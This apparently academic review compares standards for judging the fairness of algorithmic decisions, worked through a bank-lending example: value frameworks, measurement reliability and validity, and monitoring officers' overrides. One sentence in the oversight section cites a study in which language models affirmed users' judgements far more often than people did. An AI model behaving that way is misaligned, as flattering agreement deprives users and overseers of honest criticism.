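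After design, the team tests its assumptions as well as the predictions. This stage of the method deals most directly with steering. The team should study how users react, including whether they game the system and what kind of community forms around it, and find ways to act on their feedback. It can release the system on a small scale, interview users, or give different people different versions and compare the results. These tests can do harm, for example if people haven't agreed to take part or if an unfinished system treats them badly. Because conditions keep changing, the team has to keep evaluating the system.

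### Weaknesses and later work

The framework has no thresholds. A bank that found a few applicants gaming its rule, or a few who thought the rule unfair, couldn't use the framework to decide whether the problem was serious enough to withdraw the rule. A fixed threshold might not suit every setting, but without one, two careful teams could reach opposite conclusions about the same system.

The framework also leaves much to the designers. In Amsterdam, the designers went ahead with the welfare pilot although the Participation Council had told them to stop. Fish and Stark ask what designers should do when the people affected disagree with them, but offer no rule for deciding. They also describe the final evaluation as a check on whether the system contravenes the designers' values. Since they say the method works with almost any set of values, a bank that cared only about profit could do well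 on fidelity, accuracy and legibility. Only contestation would be an obstacle, and the bank would run that process too.

They call their analysis a first step and say that the method needs pilot projects and further study. They drew the method from their own attempts to put values into models, rather than from a trial comparing teams that used it with teams that didn't. They acknowledge that no formal model can guarantee that its designers' values will have the intended effects in the world.

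Fish and Stark (2022) later apply the framework themselves in *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair*, where they criticise algorithms for lacking value legibility and show how a hiring rule can hide something important. In their model, a firm offers a candidate a wage w. If she accepts, she gains w − 1 and the firm gains 2 − w, so she breaks even at a wage of 1.

Suppose the firm offers 0.5 and the market would pay her 1.5. If both sides believe nobody else would pay her more than 0.5, she accepts and ends up with −0.5. Neither side finds out it was wrong, because she never looks elsewhere. If both sides know the market wage, she rejects the same offer and ends up with 0.5. If the firm's rule is to offer everyone 0.5, it satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds in both cases. A criterion that uses only the rule's outputs therefore cannot distinguish the two cases.

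They call the first outcome "blatantly unfair" because one side gains nothing or loses, although another stable outcome would benefit both. This strongly supports the idea that fairness can depend on something outside the algorithm, in this case people's beliefs. Oddly, as they acknowledge, the outcome is still blatantly unfair if the market really would pay her only 0.5, because in another stable outcome the firm wrongly believes she has better options and pays her more. They suggest that the remedy may then be to change the market. They present the model as a thought experiment and a starting point, and don't claim to have defined fairness.

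*Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to show which values are close to each other and which are in tension, so that a wide range of people can join the evaluation. This could have helped Amsterdam's officials and its council see where they disagreed, though somebody would still have had to decide.

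Moats, Ruckenstein and colleagues, in *The dark side of public values in algorithmic systems*, draw on ethnographic studies in five European countries. They argue that appeals to values can produce the opposite of what people intended when the values are disconnected from local conditions or from the people who must realise them. This supports the emphasis on context in value fidelity. But they also list "value tickboxing" as a problem, and an organisation could easily turn four reflexive values into four boxes on a form.

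### Construct reliability and validity

Social scientists have long had to measure things they can't observe, such as intelligence or social status, which they call constructs. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply social scientists' measurement methods to algorithms and argue that many harms come from a mismatch between a construct and the way a system measures it.

Reliability means that similar inputs give similar results. Jacobs and Wallach focus on test-retest reliability, which is whether a measurement stays the same over time if the construct hasn't changed. One experienced New York teacher received an effectiveness score of 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. Britain's Universal Credit system had a similar problem because a worker's measured income depended on when she had claimed. The system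 added up wages over a month that began when she made her claim. If she received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April, it could treat her monthly income as £2,000 and cut her benefits.

A reliable measure can still be invalid, as when a ruler with misprinted marks gives the same wrong length every time. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) attributes unreliability to random errors and invalidity to systematic ones. Jacobs and Wallach describe seven types of validity.

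| Type of validity | What an assessor checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Whether the results look plausible | Income usually ranks a chief executive above a barista in social status, as one would expect |
| Content | Whether the measure captures the whole construct and nothing else | Income misses the status of a wealthy artist who earns little |
| Convergent | Whether it agrees with other measures that are already validated | A teacher got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents |
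| Discriminant | Whether it picks up a different construct by mistake | Only 18% of the patients the cost-based healthcare model selected for extra care were Black, because it measured access to care as well as need |
| Predictive | Whether it predicts related things that aren't part of the measure | Black and white patients with the same predicted costs weren't equally healthy |
| Hypothesis | Whether it supports what researchers already believe about the construct | Income should reflect the link between low status and poor health, though students from rich families may be exceptions |
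| Consequential | Whether the effects of using it are acceptable | Teachers taught to the test when schools judged them by pupils' scores |

To establish content validity, the assessor has to say which understanding of the construct the measure represents, and check that the measure includes the right components and combines them in the right way. Predictive validity differs from ordinary predictive accuracy, since the healthcare model would have lacked predictive validity even if it had predicted costs perfectly.

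Jacobs and Wallach say that validity is always a matter of degree and that assessing it can take a lot of time. Others have used the approach nonetheless. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) examines the reliability and validity of a measure of gender stereotypes in search rankings, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* applies the framework to language models used as judges.

Jacobs and Wallach treat fairness as a construct too, but an "essentially contested" one, because people understand it in conflicting ways. They argue that the COMPAS dispute was between different understandings of fairness, not over how best to measure one. Predictive parity reflects the idea that a score should mean the same for everyone, and equal error rates reflect the idea that groups should suffer comparable mistakes. Choosing between them is a choice about values, and people who can't follow the mathematics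 are easily shut out of it.

This clarifies the argument but doesn't resolve it, and it leaves designers some room to cheat. If a bank defines fairness as equal error rates, equalized odds will have excellent content validity, because the formula is the bank's own definition. Comparing the formula with an established measure won't help either, since people who disagree about what fairness is won't agree on which measure to trust. That leaves consequential validity as the main safeguard. Jacobs and Wallach say that nobody should use a measure in a setting where it would compromise values that people want to uphold.

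### Intended, embodied and realised values

Philosophers of technology distinguish between the values that designers intend, the values that a system embodies and the values that people realise by using it. A system embodies a value if its designers made it to promote that value and its design does promote it when people use the system properly. A sea dike, for example, embodies safety. A badly designed pacemaker doesn't embody well-being, although its designers intended it to. People can kill with a bread knife, but it doesn't embody killing, because nobody designed it for that.

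The distinction helps in deciding what to fix. Suppose the lending rule satisfies equal opportunity, but officers turn down a quarter of its approvals in group B. The rule embodies the value, but the officers' decisions don't realise it, so the bank should first try to change how they use the rule. If the rule's true positive rates are unequal even when officers follow it, the bank has to redesign the rule. Boston's walk-zone policy had this second kind of problem. If everyone uses the system properly and it still does harm that nobody considered, such as lowering borrowers' credit scores, the designers may have to add to the values they intended.

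Whether a rule embodies equal opportunity depends largely on what counts as its proper use. A bank may employ officers so that they can override the rule when they have relevant information that it doesn't use. If their discretion is part of proper use, a rule that becomes unfair when they exercise it never embodied equal opportunity. The bank has to settle this by deciding what the officers' job is, because studying the rule won't provide the answer. It might do better to rewrite the officers' instructions than to change the algorithm.

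The emphasis on intentions also looks too generous to designers. On this account, a system doesn't embody discrimination if nobody meant it to discriminate, however often it does. Defenders reply that once a harm occurs systematically, designers have a duty to prevent it, and the system fails to embody the opposite value until they do. This is a reasonable answer, but it depends on somebody noticing the harm. Systems that learn from new data need particular attention because they can stop promoting a value they once embodied.

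### Monitoring final decisions

An organisation can also apply a fairness criterion to the decisions people receive, whatever the algorithm recommended. One reason to do so is that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a "nebulous" relationship with what happens to people, as Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*. Narayanan wants researchers to study whole organisations, and thinks fairness metrics should be used as diagnostics, never as constraints. A bank that took this view would investigate a gap between groups rather than automatically move a cutoff.

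A bank would need to record more than repayment rates to detect the officer who turns down a quarter of the approvals in B. The rule recommends 44 applicants from B, and 33 of them get loans. If the refusals are unrelated to who would repay, 24 of the 33 borrowers repay, or 73%, the same share as when the officer followed every recommendation.

A record of overrides would show that the officer refused 11 recommended applicants from B and none from A, but this wouldn't prove that she was unfair. She might have picked out 11 of the 12 people who were going to default, in which case no repayer lost a loan. The bank can distinguish the two cases by counting repayments. Based on earlier loans, it expects 32 of the 44 recommended applicants to repay. If 32 of the 33 borrowers do, the officer was right. If only 24 do, she probably refused about eight people who would have repaid.

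This method partly avoids the selective label problem, since the bank doesn't have to observe what happens to the people she refused. It works only if the new applicants resemble the earlier ones, and it needs far more than 44 applicants, because with so few, chance could easily change the count by several people.

Monitoring also can't show whether a fair decision was worth making. Narayanan argues that even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, critics could still object that it is wrong to detain people for crimes they haven't committed. Narayanan also points out that companies selling hiring software publicise their bias audits, but apparently haven't let independent auditors test whether the software predicts job performance. One tool that analysed videos gave much higher scores when someone digitally added a bookshelf to the background.

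Narayanan is especially concerned that individual decisions lack protections such as explanations and appeals. These would complement monitoring because, even if the approval rates are equal, an applicant can point out that her file contains somebody else's debt.

Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that the quality of human oversight depends on relationships among the professionals who use a system, and between them and its developers and the people affected. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did. If so, a loan officer who asks a chatbot about a doubtful override may get less criticism than she would from a colleague. Banks offers a theory of oversight and doesn't test whether better relationships reduce discrimination, but the theory suggests that a bank shouldn't expect a monthly report on overrides to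 be enough to fix the problems it reveals.

### The standards applied to the lending example

The table applies each standard, along with compliance-robust fairness, to the lending rule.

| Standard | What it would check | Evidence needed | Who judges | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive values (Fish and Stark) | Whether equal error rates express fair lending in this setting, and what the rule leaves out | Discussions with applicants and officers, tests of assumptions, signs of gaming | The design team, including people affected | A clear conflict between goals and method, or a serious effect that nobody has dealt with; no fixed threshold |
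| Reliability and validity (Jacobs and Wallach) | Whether the bank's data measure willingness and ability to repay | Repeated scoring, other measures of creditworthiness, effects of using the scores | Researchers or auditors, with a say for people affected | A serious mismatch between construct and measure; a matter of degree |
| Intended, embodied and realised values | Whether the rule secures equal opportunity when officers use it properly, and whether they do | Design records, officers' instructions, results in use | Whoever defines proper use | A difference between what designers intended, what the rule embodies and what happens |
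| Monitoring final decisions | Whether people who would repay actually get loans at equal rates | Recommendations, overrides, loans and repayments by group | The bank, a regulator or an outside auditor | A gap above a limit set in advance, or one that triggers an investigation |
| Compliance-robust fairness (Ge and colleagues) | Whether any pattern of overrides could widen the officers' original gap | An estimate of officers' unaided decisions for each type of applicant | Anyone who can check the three conditions | Breaking any one condition |

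The rule's equal error rates alone would not satisfy any of these standards. With the officers from the earlier comparison, the rule even fails compliance-robust fairness. Content validity also overlaps heavily with the reflexive value of accuracy. Either would lead an assessor to ask whether a missed payment caused by a hospital bill belongs in the data.

Fish and Stark prefer a simple model if its designers deal with whatever it leaves out, whereas someone assessing content validity wants the measure to cover the whole construct. A bank could reconcile the two by keeping a simple rule and requiring an officer to review the cases it handles badly. But that would give officers more discretion, and so more opportunities to treat the groups differently.

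The conflict with compliance-robust fairness is sharper. Suppose better data show that both the bank's records and its officers underestimate self-employed applicants in A. That would be a reason to recommend more of them, but compliance-robust fairness forbids doing so.

Another disagreement is whether the criterion should change. To monitor decisions over time, a bank has to keep using the same one. Value contestation lets applicants persuade the bank that its criterion was wrong, but a bank with embarrassing results would also have a motive to agree. It could reduce that temptation by publishing results under both the old and new criteria for a few years.

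Whether the bank uses a criterion as a constraint or a diagnostic can matter more than which criterion it chooses. Suppose the officer who learned about the hospital bills approves five more people in B who go on to repay. B's true positive rate rises from 80% to 93% (37 of 40), while A's stays at 80%. She has to stop if equal opportunity is a constraint, but if it is a diagnostic, the bank investigates the gap, learns about the hospital bills and checks whether applicants in A have the same problem.

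### Detecting a loss of fairness caused by steering

Only monitoring directly detects overrides that make decisions less fair. The rule's scores don't change when an officer ignores them, so tests of their reliability and of most types of validity give the same results as before. Assessing consequential validity would require examining the final decisions, which amounts to monitoring. Compliance-robust fairness limits in advance how much harm overrides can do, but it doesn't detect that harm.

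Gaming is easier to miss. If ten of A's defaulters learn to get past the rule, as in the earlier example, the bank lends to 66 people in A, of whom 48 repay. The repayment rate among A's borrowers falls from 86% to 73%, the same as in B. A bank that monitored only predictive parity would conclude that its lending had become fairer, even though equalized odds no longer held. The fall within A is the useful warning, because an approval there no longer predicts repayment as well as it did. A team following Fish and Stark would at least be looking for gaming, but it would need figures like these to tell how much harm the gaming had done.

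Changing the cutoff can also leave the underlying scores unchanged. When British police forces abandoned the higher confidence threshold for facial recognition, an auditor who examined only the similarity scores would have found nothing new. The forces needed to compare wrong matches across groups at the threshold they were using. Compliance-robust fairness doesn't cover this case either, because a new cutoff produces new recommendations and someone has to check the three conditions again.

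Test-retest reliability is a good first criterion for a language model. A bank can submit the same applicants several times, first with identical instructions and then with different wordings. If changing "reliable" to "stable" alters the ranking much more than repetition does, the bank has to decide whether the two words mean the same thing. If they do, the change in ranking is a measurement error. Otherwise, the user who chose the word has changed what the bank is looking for, and someone should ask whether that user had the authority to change it.
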